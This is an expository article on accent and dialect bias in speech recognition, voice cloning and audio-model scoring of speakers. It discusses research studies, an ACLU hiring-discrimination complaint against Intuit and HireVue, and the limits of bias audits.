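The evidence that Black tutors used more talk moves is weaker than the table suggests. Their lead in the experts' labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). When RoBERTa did the labeling, their lead was significant on human transcripts (p = 0.017) but not on Whisper's (p = 0.126), though this does not show that the two results differ reliably. After adjusting for repeated utterances by the same tutor, the odds of a detected talk move were 1.56 times as high for Black tutors on human transcripts and still 1.31 times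 as high on Whisper's. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 26 tutors.

The results for the classifier's accuracy were similar. On Whisper's transcripts, the odds of a wrong label were 1.5 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors (p = 0.013). On human transcripts, they were 1.31 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

### What retraining repaired

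Ezema and colleagues tried two repairs. They fine-tuned Whisper, which means training it further, on about 8,000 utterances from each group of tutors. Separately, they retrained RoBERTa on both human and machine transcripts so that it could learn to cope with Whisper's mistakes. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy as F1, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Version | WER, Black tutors | WER, white tutors | F1, Black tutors | F1, white tutors |
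|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 44% | 32% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned Whisper | 35% | 28% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Retrained RoBERTa | 44% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Original RoBERTa on human transcripts | – | – | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Fine-tuning Whisper cut the gap in word error rate from 12 points to 7. It also recovered almost half of the accuracy that machine transcription had taken away for Black tutors, without reducing accuracy for white tutors. Retraining RoBERTa reversed a small gap in F1, but mainly by making the labels for white tutors worse, as some of Amazon's repairs had done with transcripts.

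After fine-tuning, F1 was higher for Black tutors, but the odds of a wrong label were still 1.39 times as high for them (p = 0.053). The two measures can conflict because this version of F1 weights all types of talk move equally, including those that occur in fewer than 1% of utterances, while the odds weight all utterances equally. The ratio of 1.39 is close to the 1.31 on human transcripts, so further improvements to the recognizer might not reduce it much.

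Ezema and colleagues kept the test utterances out of the fine-tuning data but apparently included other speech from the same tutors, so the gain could be smaller for new tutors. They also did not report how often the system detected talk moves after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the Black tutors' lead returned.

The immediate stakes were low because the nonprofit used the scores to coach tutors rather than evaluate them, and only the coaches received the scores. If an employer used such counts to decide pay or promotion, the same errors would cost some tutors money.

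### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Hiring software can use the same steps. An applicant records answers to set questions, a recognizer transcribes them and another program scores the text. Some newer audio models can instead rate an interview directly from the sound. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three partners brought a complaint about interview-scoring software on behalf of a woman identified as D.K. They filed it with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to Public Justice (2025), one of the partners.

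D.K. is a Deaf Pawnee woman who uses American Sign Language and speaks English with what the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) calls a deaf accent. She had worked seasonally for Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, since 2019 and earned a bonus every year. The ACLU alleges that Intuit learned early on that speech recognition failed for her. An Intuit program that measured how closely she followed a script on customer calls gave her low scores because it misrecognized her words. Her supervisors told her they could not fix the measurement, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

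In 2024, D.K. applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to complete an automated video interview on HireVue's platform. She had warned Intuit's accessibility team a year earlier that the platform might exclude disabled applicants. She asked for a human captioner so she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but the ACLU says she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which contained mistakes.

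Intuit rejected her in August. Feedback she received the next month advised her to give more concise, direct answers and to "practice active listening". The ACLU argues that both companies violated Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in employment.

The complaint makes two claims about speech recognition. The first concerns the automatic captions that D.K. had to read, and her own experience supports it. The second is that HireVue's recognizer probably misrecognized her answers and that this lowered her score. To support the second claim, the ACLU cites research on other systems, including the 2020 audit and a study in which recognizers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It also argues that recognizers tend to do worse on Native American English. The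 complaint does not include a transcript or score from D.K.'s interview, and she inferred from the feedback's return address and generic wording that it was automated.

Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit". HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". If he is right, there was no automated score for transcription errors to lower. The claim about captions would remain, although Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. Interview records could settle whether software or a person evaluated D.K.'s answers, but the ACLU says Intuit had given her only minimal documents from her personnel file.

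No ruling or settlement appears to be public. In *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, a 2026 commentary on employment law, Bussing notes that cases before an administrative agency are hard to follow from outside, and she expects this one to settle. She also writes that the interview transcripts "were a mess", but the complaint itself does not establish this.

In October 2026, the ACLU asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation, mainly over a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU (2026) also warned that AI video interviewing tools of the kind Criteria sells can perform worse for people with accents. Its announcement of the complaint did not include a test of Criteria's own tool on accented speech.

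### What a legally required audit covers

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools audited for bias and to tell candidates before using them. The city's 2023 rules require the audit to compare results by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. They do not require comparisons by accent, dialect, first language or disability. Federal law can treat accent discrimination as national origin discrimination, but the city's rules do not require comparisons by national origin either.

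The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio.

An accent gap can disappear in these calculations. Suppose a tool selects 53% of applicants with a mainstream accent and 23% of those with another accent, and 10% of the applicants in every racial group have the other accent. The tool then selects 50% of each racial group, so every impact ratio by race is 1.0. The ratio by accent is 0.43, but the rules do not require anyone to calculate it.

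An audit by race can still reveal part of a gap if accent and race are closely related. But the rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so Native American applicants will often be missing from the results. Even if there were enough Pawnee applicants like D.K. to meet that threshold, the results would not show whether deaf applicants did worse.

Impact ratios also measure only differences in outcomes, not whether the scores were correct. If the tutoring system's counts had been selection rates, the ratio on machine transcripts would have been 0.98, almost equal. On human transcripts, it would have been 0.87, with white tutors scoring lower. The errors in Black tutors' transcripts would have made the tool look fairer. An auditor would notice this only by rescoring some applicants from human transcripts.

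### The work of being understood

WER and decision rates don't measure the effort people put into being understood. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson about this effort. The participants were mostly Black, Hispanic, French Creole or Native American, and all described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects. They answered the same questionnaire, some in recorded interviews and others online.

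When a device failed to understand them, 83% of participants repeated themselves. At the three sites where the questionnaire listed these options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% changed their words. About a quarter of all participants imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking. One person on the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

Some people blamed themselves even when they knew the technology was at fault. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," a participant in Atlanta said. More than half agreed that the technology did not take their cultural or ethnic background into account, and 27% felt self-conscious about their speech when using it. Even so, three-quarters were willing to provide voice samples to improve it, though one of them wanted to be paid.

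The study shows what these harms can be, but not how much more often speakers of underrepresented dialects experience them. It had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to their phones. The participants were volunteers, and some may have joined because of bad experiences. Half of them said they "stop using technology" when it fails, which Liang and Wassink interpret as giving it up completely. But since everyone in the study reported using voice technology regularly, many who said this probably meant that they gave up on a particular attempt or device.

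These reactions can also distort a company's own measurements. Its recordings contain speech that users have already adjusted for the recognizer, and they leave out people who have quit. Suppose half of a group's 100 users have a WER of 10% and the other half 30%, for an average of 20%. If 25 of the worse-served users quit, the average falls to about 17%, even though the recognizer has not improved.

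## Accents in synthetic voices

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems can fail people by offering no voice with their accent, or by changing their accent when cloning their voice. Liang and Wassink, whose participants felt that speech recognition ignored their backgrounds, point to similar complaints about synthetic voices. These failures are harder to measure than a recognizer's errors on accented speech, because no reference transcript shows how a voice should sound, and some common scores improve when the accent disappears.

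### How a voice loses its accent

A TTS system learns to pronounce words from recordings, and a few prestigious varieties dominate most collections. Lin and colleagues trace this to "standard language ideology", the belief that some varieties are correct and others improper. *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) compares 24 systems that compress or generate speech, and notes that most of the models learned mainly from US English. Other languages have the same problem. According to *LLM-to-Speech* (2026), the Arabic in XTTS, an open voice-cloning model, is mainly Modern Standard Arabic and Gulf dialects. The paper describes further training to produce Egyptian Arabic.

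Pronunciation dictionaries, which many TTS systems use to convert text into speech sounds, can also impose a standard accent. A dictionary of American English gives "futile" the same ending as "brutal", so a system that relies on it will tend to pronounce the word that way in any voice. If the dictionary lists one vowel for both "cot" and "caught", the system has no instruction to pronounce them differently, even in the voice of a speaker who does.

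Some voice-cloning systems use a language model to predict audio tokens, which largely determine pronunciation and rhythm. Another network then gives the speech the timbre of the prompt, a short recording of the person whose voice is being cloned. The person's accent can disappear when the language model predicts the pronunciations most common in its training data.

In *Singlish, Can or Not?*, Kukanov and Chai (2026) cloned the voices of speakers of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The two systems they used, Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3, kept the speakers' timbre but flattened their accent. Particles such as "lah" survived because they were in the text. They then trained Chatterbox's language model further on 50 Singlish speakers, without changing the network that generates the sound. This moved the accent closer to real Singlish on an automatic measure. In CosyVoice 3, retraining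 the language model also had the most noticeable effect on accent, while retraining the network after it made no difference they could hear.

The changes can be small shifts in the vowels. In *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels, in the speech of a man from Edinburgh. In the XTTS version of his voice, the vowels had different formants and were further apart than in his own speech, especially those in the middle of the vowel range. When the researchers converted his recording to a spectrogram and back to sound, the vowels matched the original almost perfectly.

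### Two voice services and five accents

In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, through interviews and two surveys. Both offer stock voices with labels such as "Australian" and can clone a customer's voice.

For the survey of stock voices, the researchers generated 58 voices with five accent labels. They recruited 250 people with those accents, and each listened to five voices labeled with their own accent, without knowing that the labels matched. The listeners rated the quality of each voice and chose its accent from the five labels. They agreed with the service this often:

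| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Guessing at random would have produced about 20% agreement. ElevenLabs' lowest results are below that because almost everyone thought those voices were American or British. The 0% comes from six voices, and the survey included no human voices, so we don't know how often Australians would have recognized a real Australian in the same test. The labels were also very broad. Speechify's "African" voices were Kenyan, Nigerian and Tanzanian, while ElevenLabs' were all Nigerian.

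The problem did not show up in the quality ratings. On a five-point scale, no accent differed significantly from American, and ElevenLabs scored 0.29 points higher than Speechify. The nine quality questions covered qualities such as clarity, speed and pleasantness, so an "Australian" voice that sounds American can still score well. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out differences of about 0.3 points between accents.

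For the survey of clones, Michel and colleagues used recordings from the Speech Accent Archive. They asked 250 people to listen to pairs of recordings and clones, without telling them which was which, and to rate how well one voice imitated the other's speech style. ElevenLabs clones received an average rating of 78.5% and Speechify clones 69%, with little difference between accents.

That is weak evidence that the services clone all accents equally well. "Speech style" can include timbre and pace as well as accent, and because the order was random, some listeners rated how well the real person imitated the clone. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that many speakers in the archive are immigrants, so their country of birth may not match their accent. The services also ranked in the opposite order from the label test, so an auditor who tested only stock voices or only clones would get a misleading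 picture of both companies.

In the interviews, 26 people listened to clones of their own voices. Fifteen said Speechify had neutralized their accent, removed it or given them the wrong one. Fewer people complained of a wrong accent from ElevenLabs, but six said it exaggerated or filtered theirs. Eight said the ElevenLabs clone was indistinguishable from their recording. These counts are only a rough guide, because the researchers recruited partly through their own networks and told participants which service had made each clone.

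The study's title quotes a participant with an Indian accent, who was describing a voice assistant rather than a clone. The assistant offered one Indian voice. The participant thought everyone would recognize it as Indian, but it sounded nothing like the participant's own voice and sometimes felt "like mockery". They used the default voice instead.

### Clones of standard and regional speakers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, compared voice clones of 20 standard Mandarin speakers and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents. They gave ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice about 20 seconds of each person's speech, and had each service generate three utterances that the person had also recorded. Sixty-seven native Mandarin speakers, none from the accented speakers' dialect region, rated how closely each clone resembled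 the original speaker and how easy each recording was to understand.

Listeners found the clones of accented speakers less similar to the originals. The odds of a higher similarity rating were about 3.7 times as high for standard speakers with AnyVoice and 3.4 times as high with MiniMax. ElevenLabs showed no reliable difference, but listeners rated its clones lower overall. Clones were easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was greater for accented speakers. Yang and colleagues suggest that cloning weakens the accent, which makes the speech clearer but less like the speaker.

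The accented recordings come from a collection of conversations and the standard ones from a collection made for TTS, so the results may reflect this difference rather than accent. If conversational speech is less clear, a clone that pronounces the same words carefully will be easier to understand and less like the original, whatever the speaker's accent. The services may also have trained on the standard collection, which is public. Recording both groups in the same way, on the same texts, would be a better test.

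Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, made new recordings, which the cloning systems are unlikely to have seen. They cloned a man and a woman from each of Scotland and Australia with two open systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT. As a control, they used a program called SPARC to rebuild the real recordings from estimates of how the speaker's mouth moved, which should preserve the accent better than the timbre. Forty-seven listeners from the speakers' own regions compared each result with a real recording of the same sentence. They gave these average ratings for accent similarity, out of five:

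| Speaker | F5-TTS clone | MaskGCT clone | SPARC control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian woman | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Australian man | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Scottish woman | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Scottish man | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The Scottish clones got lower ratings than the Australian ones. This is probably not because the Scottish listeners were stricter, since they rated the control higher than the Australian listeners did. But four speakers are too few to show that these systems generally clone Scottish accents worse. Even large benchmarks can have too few speakers per accent. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 cloning models on 12 accents, but declined to rank the accents because four of them had only one speaker each.

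### Listener ratings

Listening test results depend on who listens. In the test by Huang and colleagues, 19 of the 25 listeners were American. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent rated accent similarity 4.24 out of five on average, while the others rated it 3.96. The two groups also differed on unaltered human recordings (4.83 and 4.65), so at least part of the gap came from the listeners rather than the systems.

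MaskGCT averaged 4.5 for accent in that test, but only about 2.5 when Scottish listeners judged Scottish voices. The tests also used different reference recordings. Zhong and colleagues point out that the earlier test compared clones with the voice prompt instead of a recording of the same sentence, and a changed vowel is easier to miss when the words differ.

Even local listeners may not notice the difference between a cloned accent and a real one. For the Edinburgh study, Zhong and colleagues asked people who were born and lived in Scotland whether an XTTS clone or a nearly unchanged copy of a human recording sounded more like a real Edinburgh speaker. In the simplest version of the test, listeners showed no preference for the human copy. They chose it in 64% of comparisons only after the researchers supplied a transcript, asked them to highlight the differences and excluded people who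 could not identify the accent. That screening removed a quarter of the participants, so the result applies to people with a fairly good ear for accents.

Listeners also find it hard to separate accent from voice. SPARC badly distorted the Australian woman's timbre, and listeners gave its accent the lowest rating of the three versions of her voice. Yet the same listeners marked fewer parts of words as sounding different for SPARC (16%) than for the two clones (18% and 20%).

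### Speaker similarity and accent classifiers

A voice clone can score high on speaker similarity even when its accent differs from the original speaker's. The usual automatic test compares the clone's speaker embedding with the original's. Embedding models learn to tell people apart, which they may do mostly from timbre. *Accent Vector* (2026) presents a method for giving a voice one of six accents, such as Spanish or Hindi, while speaker similarity stays around 0.9, where 1 is identical.

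In the Mandarin study, clones were further from the original voices for accented speakers (a distance of 0.49) than for standard speakers (0.42), as measured by one common embedding model. But different recordings of the same person were also further apart for accented speakers. After Yang and colleagues subtracted this normal variation, the distances for the two groups were almost the same (0.07 and 0.08), although listeners had heard a difference.

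Huang and colleagues found much better agreement. Across their 24 systems, average speaker similarity had a correlation of 0.90 with listeners' accent ratings, compared with 0.81 for a measure designed for accents. This is compatible with the Scottish and Australian test, because some of Huang's systems distort speech so badly that they lose both voice and accent, and almost any similarity score will separate them from the good ones. For single recordings, the correlation was only 0.34. In the Scottish and Australian test, it was −0.32 with the same type of embedding, so clones with higher speaker similarity tended to get lower accent ratings.

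Accent classifiers seem better suited to the task, but the two that Zhong and colleagues tested had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.27 with the accent ratings. One of them better predicted how much of a sentence listeners would mark as different (0.46). None of the seven automatic measures predicted well which parts of the words listeners would mark, with correlations of at most 0.22.

A classifier may also score an exaggerated accent higher than a real one, since exaggeration can make an accent easier to identify. In the Singlish results, clones from the retrained Chatterbox scored higher than human speech, with an accent similarity to the prompt of 0.67, compared with 0.63 for other real sentences by the same speakers. People vary from one sentence to the next, so a system can score higher by copying a single recording too closely.

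### Why word error rate is circular

Developers often run synthetic speech through a recognizer and treat a low word error rate (WER) as a sign of clear speech. But recognizers tend to do best on standard varieties, so a cloned voice that drifts toward the standard gets a better score. Developers who pick the model with the lowest WER may therefore choose the one that removes most of the accent.

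Kukanov and Chai used a version of Whisper adapted to Singlish, and it still gave the flattened clones a better score than real Singaporeans:

| Speech | WER | Predicted naturalness, out of 5 | Accent similarity to the real sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speakers | 17.3% | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Chatterbox as released | 11.5% | 3.3 | 0.51 |
| Chatterbox retrained on Singlish | 15.4% | 2.8 | 0.64 |

The naturalness score, which comes from a program that predicts human ratings, also ranked the real speakers last. Accent is probably only part of the reason. The real recordings are conversations, which are harder to transcribe than a clone's careful reading, and the naturalness program was trained mostly on clean studio speech. The study had no human listeners, so it can't show which version Singaporeans would find most natural.

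Zhong and colleagues tested the circularity more directly by deliberately damaging a model. They trained XTTS further on a single American speaker, then used it to clone the voices of people from Edinburgh. After 30,000 training steps, the clones' vowels had moved further from the originals, but their WER had fallen from 1.3% to 0.4%. The nearly unchanged copies of human speech had a WER of 1.7%. With still more training, the clones' WER rose again, so WER did not track how much of the accent remained. Zhong and colleagues advise against using WER or predicted naturalness to evaluate accents.

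WER can still help detect missing or invented words. CosyVoice 3 had a WER of 19.2% on Singlish, partly because it invented text. Retraining cut this to 14.7% and brought the accent closer to the original. Developers can use WER to find these errors if people who know the accent check the pronunciation separately.

Recognizers can also influence the training data. Kukanov and Chai discarded the roughly 14% of recordings on which the Singlish recognizer had a WER above 50%. Many of these had faulty transcripts, but such a filter can also remove the speakers whom recognizers transcribe least accurately. Clones with weakened accents are a poor substitute for real speakers as test material, since tests with human voices can reveal larger gaps.

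### Whether a system should reproduce an accent

People who lose the ability to speak may want a voice clone that still sounds like them, including their accent. Zhong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people distinguished recordings of themselves from synthetic copies 87% of the time, mainly by accent and prosody. A familiar accent may also make a voice more welcome. One Nigerian participant in Michel and colleagues' study said a familiar accent gave them a sense of belonging, and another participant said Nigerian voices would be easier to understand in the region.

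Speakers may not want a synthetic voice to copy every feature of their dialect. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite chatbot replies in African American English (AAE) at three strengths. A text-to-speech model read some of them aloud in a voice based on a clip from CORAAL, a corpus of African American speech. AAE speakers favored the spoken chatbots with an African American voice and subtle AAE features, but text chatbots often did worse in AAE than in mainstream English. The written versions relied heavily on respelling words to show pronunciation, which may have looked like parody. The study used only one voice for each accent, so some of the preference could be for that particular voice.

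Faithful accents also make impersonation more convincing. ElevenLabs' realistic clones worried the interviewees more than Speechify's did, and 52% of responses favored a robotic clone because listeners could tell it was artificial. Voice actors can also lose work to clones made from their recordings without permission, according to Lin and colleagues. Imitating an accent no longer requires recordings of accented English, since *Accent Vector* produces it after training on speech in another language, such as Spanish.

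Poor accent cloning is a bad defense against fraud. It protects people with mainstream accents least, because voice-cloning systems imitate them best, and it will protect others less as the systems improve. Watermarks, which Michel and colleagues recommend, could help identify synthetic speech in any accent.

Other developers remove accents deliberately. Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, adjust a model's internal activity to produce what they call "accent-free voice cloning" that keeps the speaker's timbre. *PHONOS* (2026), funded by a US intelligence research agency, aims to neutralize accents in live speech. In dubbing, the original speaker's accent can carry over into a language that the character is supposed to speak fluently. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, treat this as a fault to correct. On one model,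 their method raised a score for native-sounding speech from 3.5 to 4.3 out of five with speaker similarity unchanged, though a language model assigned the scores.

Some speakers want a more neutral voice too. Five interviewees considered using a clone for work, such as giving a presentation, and described their Speechify clones as aspirational because they sounded polished and less accented. This preference can be a response to prejudice. Two interviewees, one from the American South and one from northern England, said their parents had taught them to change their accents so people would not think they were unintelligent.

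An accent setting would let speakers choose how their cloned voices sound, but only if the system can reproduce their accents faithfully. Currently, a system may neutralize a speaker's accent by default and offer no way to keep it. Some speakers want that result and others don't, so an auditor has to ask what each speaker wanted before scoring the clone.

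## Audio models that score the same script differently by accent

Audio language models can rate how well a person speaks, and some give the same script a different score when the accent changes. Ahia and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Cost of Sounding Different* with four models that rated job interviews, presentations and English tests. The models transcribed the speech well but described it as mumbled. An audit that measured only word error rate would have missed the problem.

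Some companies use AI to score interview answers on clarity, keywords or sentiment, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), and schools use voice AI for oral reading tests.

### The matched-guise test

The method behind such studies dates from around 1960, when the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues in Montreal had bilingual people read the same passage in French and in English. Listeners rated each speaker's personality without knowing that they were hearing the same people twice. They tended to rate the English versions more favorably, a difference that the speakers' voices could not explain. Later researchers compared accents and dialects instead of languages.

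Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to written text in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave language models texts in African American English (AAE) and equivalent texts in mainstream US English, without mentioning race. They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with a given adjective:

association = average over text pairs of log( P(adjective | AAE text) / P(adjective | mainstream text) )

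If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the African American English text and 0.2% after the other text, the ratio is two and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A value of zero means that the dialect made no difference. Dialect alone changed the models' judgments, including which jobs they matched with the writers.

The size of the effect depends on the test design. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets on a scale, either one at a time or with both versions in view, and found greater bias in direct comparison. Employers usually compare applicants with one another, so tests in which models rate each recording separately could understate the effect on hiring.

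Comparing only two dialects also leaves it unclear whether a model responds to the writer's apparent race or to the dialect's low prestige. Abdullah and Orji, at Dalhousie University in Canada, therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but not in race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), they gave models four versions of each of 260 sentences and asked about the writer as a tenant, a neighbor or a roommate. The study covered ten models and more than half a million scored judgments, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). The study found that models associated the varieties with different stereotypes.

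Orji told Dalhousie News that dialect must cause any difference, since all four versions have the same meaning, but that claim is slightly too strong. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, which may contain more dialect features than people would use, even though two native speakers checked them. The wording also differs between versions, so a model being tested could be responding partly to how formal a sentence looks.

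People with different accents can read the same script, so a speech test can keep the wording constant. But speech also introduces differences in voice, speed and recording quality. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested audio models on spoken exam questions and found that changing the speech rate affected its measure of bias noticeably more than changing the volume. If the Nigerian voices in a test are slower than the American ones, a difference in scores could come from the pace rather than the accent.

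### Four models and five accents

Ahia and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Audio 1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Omni. The scripts were spoken in American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian accents. Each model scored delivery (how the person spoke) and content (what the person said) separately, from one to seven.

Delivery scores can legitimately vary between recordings of the same script, because one person may speak more clearly than another, but content scores should not, since the words are identical.

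Whether a delivery gap is acceptable also depends on how the score is used. In an English test, pronunciation may be part of what the examiner wants to measure. In a job interview, it is relevant only if it affects the work, and many Indian and Nigerian applicants have spoken English since childhood. A gap that is defensible in a pronunciation test may therefore be discrimination in a hiring tool, so an auditor can't apply one rule to all delivery gaps.

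### Accurate transcripts of "mumbled" speech

An accent can lower a score through transcription errors or through the model's judgment of the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) shows that errors in automatic subtitles also lowered human audiences' ratings of both the speaker and the content.

The models in the Ahia study transcribed the speech well, so misrecognition is unlikely to explain most of the score differences. The accurate transcription also makes the models' explanation, mumbling, suspect, because a listener who could not make out the words could not have written them down.

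This argument is strong but not conclusive, because good recognizers can also use context to transcribe speech that really is mumbled. A model that recognizes "thank you for the opp" can guess the rest. To check for this, an auditor could ask people familiar with the accent to write down single words cut from the recordings, where context is of little help. If they understand the Nigerian and American recordings equally well, the description "mumbled" is wrong. An average WER could also hide errors in a few recordings that received very low scores, so the auditor could compare only recordings that the model transcribed perfectly.

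A model may also use the audio differently when it rates a speaker than when it transcribes a recording. Even transcription can depend on who appears to be speaking. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) paired the same audio with different faces and found that transcription accuracy changed by up to 4.05 percentage points. Video interviews therefore need a separate test.

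A defender of the models could reply that clarity depends on how easily listeners understand speech, as well as how accurately. Listeners spend more mental effort on speech with a foreign accent even when they understand it accurately, according to earlier research cited in *Listening Effort Across Non-Native and Regional Accents* (2025). A delivery score that predicts this effort would be informative to someone rehearsing a presentation, for example.

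But the effort needed to understand speech depends on the listener as well as the speaker. Listeners in Ohio may need effort to understand a Nigerian accent that listeners in Lagos follow easily, and a single delivery score does not specify whose effort it measures. If the model's training data were mostly American, its score may reflect how easily Americans understand the speech. A better prompt would name the intended audience, and a more useful answer would identify words that this audience might miss. The label "mumbled" specifies neither the audience nor the words, and it attributes to the speaker's articulation a difficulty that may come from the listener's unfamiliarity with the accent.

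### Content scores on identical words

The effort argument cannot justify a difference in content scores. If a model gives the same words a lower content score in one accent than in another, either it has misrecognized some of the words or its inferences about the speaker have affected the score.

Even without bias, a model can give the same recording different scores on different runs. An auditor can measure this variation by submitting each recording several times. The auditor can also request the two scores separately, because a comment such as "mumbled" in the model's first answer may affect the next score. Comparing both scores with a content score based on the written script alone would show how much the audio changes them.

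One fix is to use that text-only score in the product too and use the audio only to score delivery. This works only if the transcripts are accurate for everyone, and wording can still put some speakers at a disadvantage. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models rated 100 pairs of interview questions and answers. Answers with hedges such as "I think" received ratings 25.6% lower on average than equally good answers without them. *Invisible Filters* (2025) examined how language models rate interview transcripts, stripped of identifying details, from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. This test is closer to real use, but the two groups gave different answers, so a gap in scores could reflect the quality of the answers as well as their style.

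### Synthetic and human test voices

Synthetic voices make a matched-guise test easier because a researcher can produce hundreds of recordings of one script without background noise or slips of the tongue. But Ahia and colleagues also tested the models on 52 human speakers, and the score gaps were larger than with synthetic voices.

One likely reason is that speech synthesis weakens accents, which leaves a model less to penalize. Ahia and colleagues used voices from ElevenLabs. In a survey by Michel and colleagues, that service's "African" stock voices, all of them Nigerian, mostly sounded American or British to listeners. Voice clones can also be clearer than the people they imitate, as Yang and colleagues found for Mandarin speakers with regional accents. Both effects would make a model look fairer in a synthetic test than it is with real speech.

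Alternatively, the human recordings may have differed in more than accent, since people hesitate, use different microphones and read at different speeds. Neither result alone gives the true gap, because the human one is closer to what users would experience and the synthetic one isolates accent better.

The number of speakers also limits what the human test can establish. If the 52 people were spread evenly over the five accents, there were about ten in each. Suppose that people with the same accent differ from one another by half a point on the seven-point scale. The margin of error for the gap between two groups of ten would be about 0.45 points either way, however many answers each person recorded. Ten speakers per accent are enough to confirm a large gap, but too few to rank accents a few tenths of a point apart.

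*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* reached a more reassuring conclusion about synthetic speech. It cloned the voices of one American, one British and one Indian speaker, used each clone to read 400 exam questions, and found patterns of bias close to those with ordinary synthetic voices. But the clones came from Chatterbox, one of the systems that flattened Singaporean accents in Kukanov and Chai's test. If both kinds of synthetic speech weaken the accent, their agreement can't show what happens with real speech. The exam questions also had right and wrong answers, so the test is weak evidence of how a model rates a person.

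If an audit that uses only synthetic speech finds a score gap between accents, that is a warning worth investigating. Finding no gap is only weak evidence that people with those accents will get equal scores. Before running the test, the auditor should have local listeners confirm that they recognize the accents. The auditor can then use a smaller set of human recordings, made on the same equipment, to check whether the synthetic speech understates the gap.

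### A larger test with human recordings

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used only human recordings, and its results for job candidates look much milder. The study tested 12 audio models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on five tasks. In one, the model acted as a senior HR manager and assessed a candidate's competence, style, cultural fit and pay. In the others, it suggested hobbies for the speaker, profiled a luxury shopper, wrote a story about an imaginary person or cast the speaker in a film.

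Earlier tests often used multiple-choice questions, which can detect only the stereotypes that the researchers thought to list. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), for example, is a spoken version of such a test. On its questions about race or ethnicity, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between American and British voices. Both accents have high prestige, so this result may not extend to Nigerian or Indian accents.

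In *VIBE* the models answered freely. A second language model turned each answer into a list of traits, such as an occupation or a budget level, and a person who checked 2,280 of these agreed with 97.2%. Lin, Hirota and colleagues then compared how often each group of speakers received each trait:

score = 100 × (average over groups of ½ Σ |P(trait | group) − average P(trait)|) / (1 − 1/G)

The sum runs over the possible traits, and G is the number of groups. A score of zero means all groups received the same mix of traits, and 100 means no two groups had a trait in common. The highest score in the study, 46, was for one model's hobby suggestions to men and women. For two groups, a score of 46 means the distributions overlap by about 54%, although the paper describes them as barely overlapping.

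The main accent data came from 406 people, representing six first languages, who all read the same paragraph. In a second collection, 24 people each read the same 400 sentences.

| Task | Average score, 406 speakers | Models with a significant effect | Gemini's score | Average score, 24 speakers | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies | 12.3 | 6 of 12 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 7 of 12 |
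| Luxury shopper | 11.7 | 3 of 12 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 8 of 12 |
| Story | 9.9 | 6 of 12 | 10.1 | 6.0 | 7 of 12 |
| Film casting | 8.3 | 3 of 12 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 9 of 12 |
| Job candidate | 2.3 | 1 of 12 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7 of 12 |

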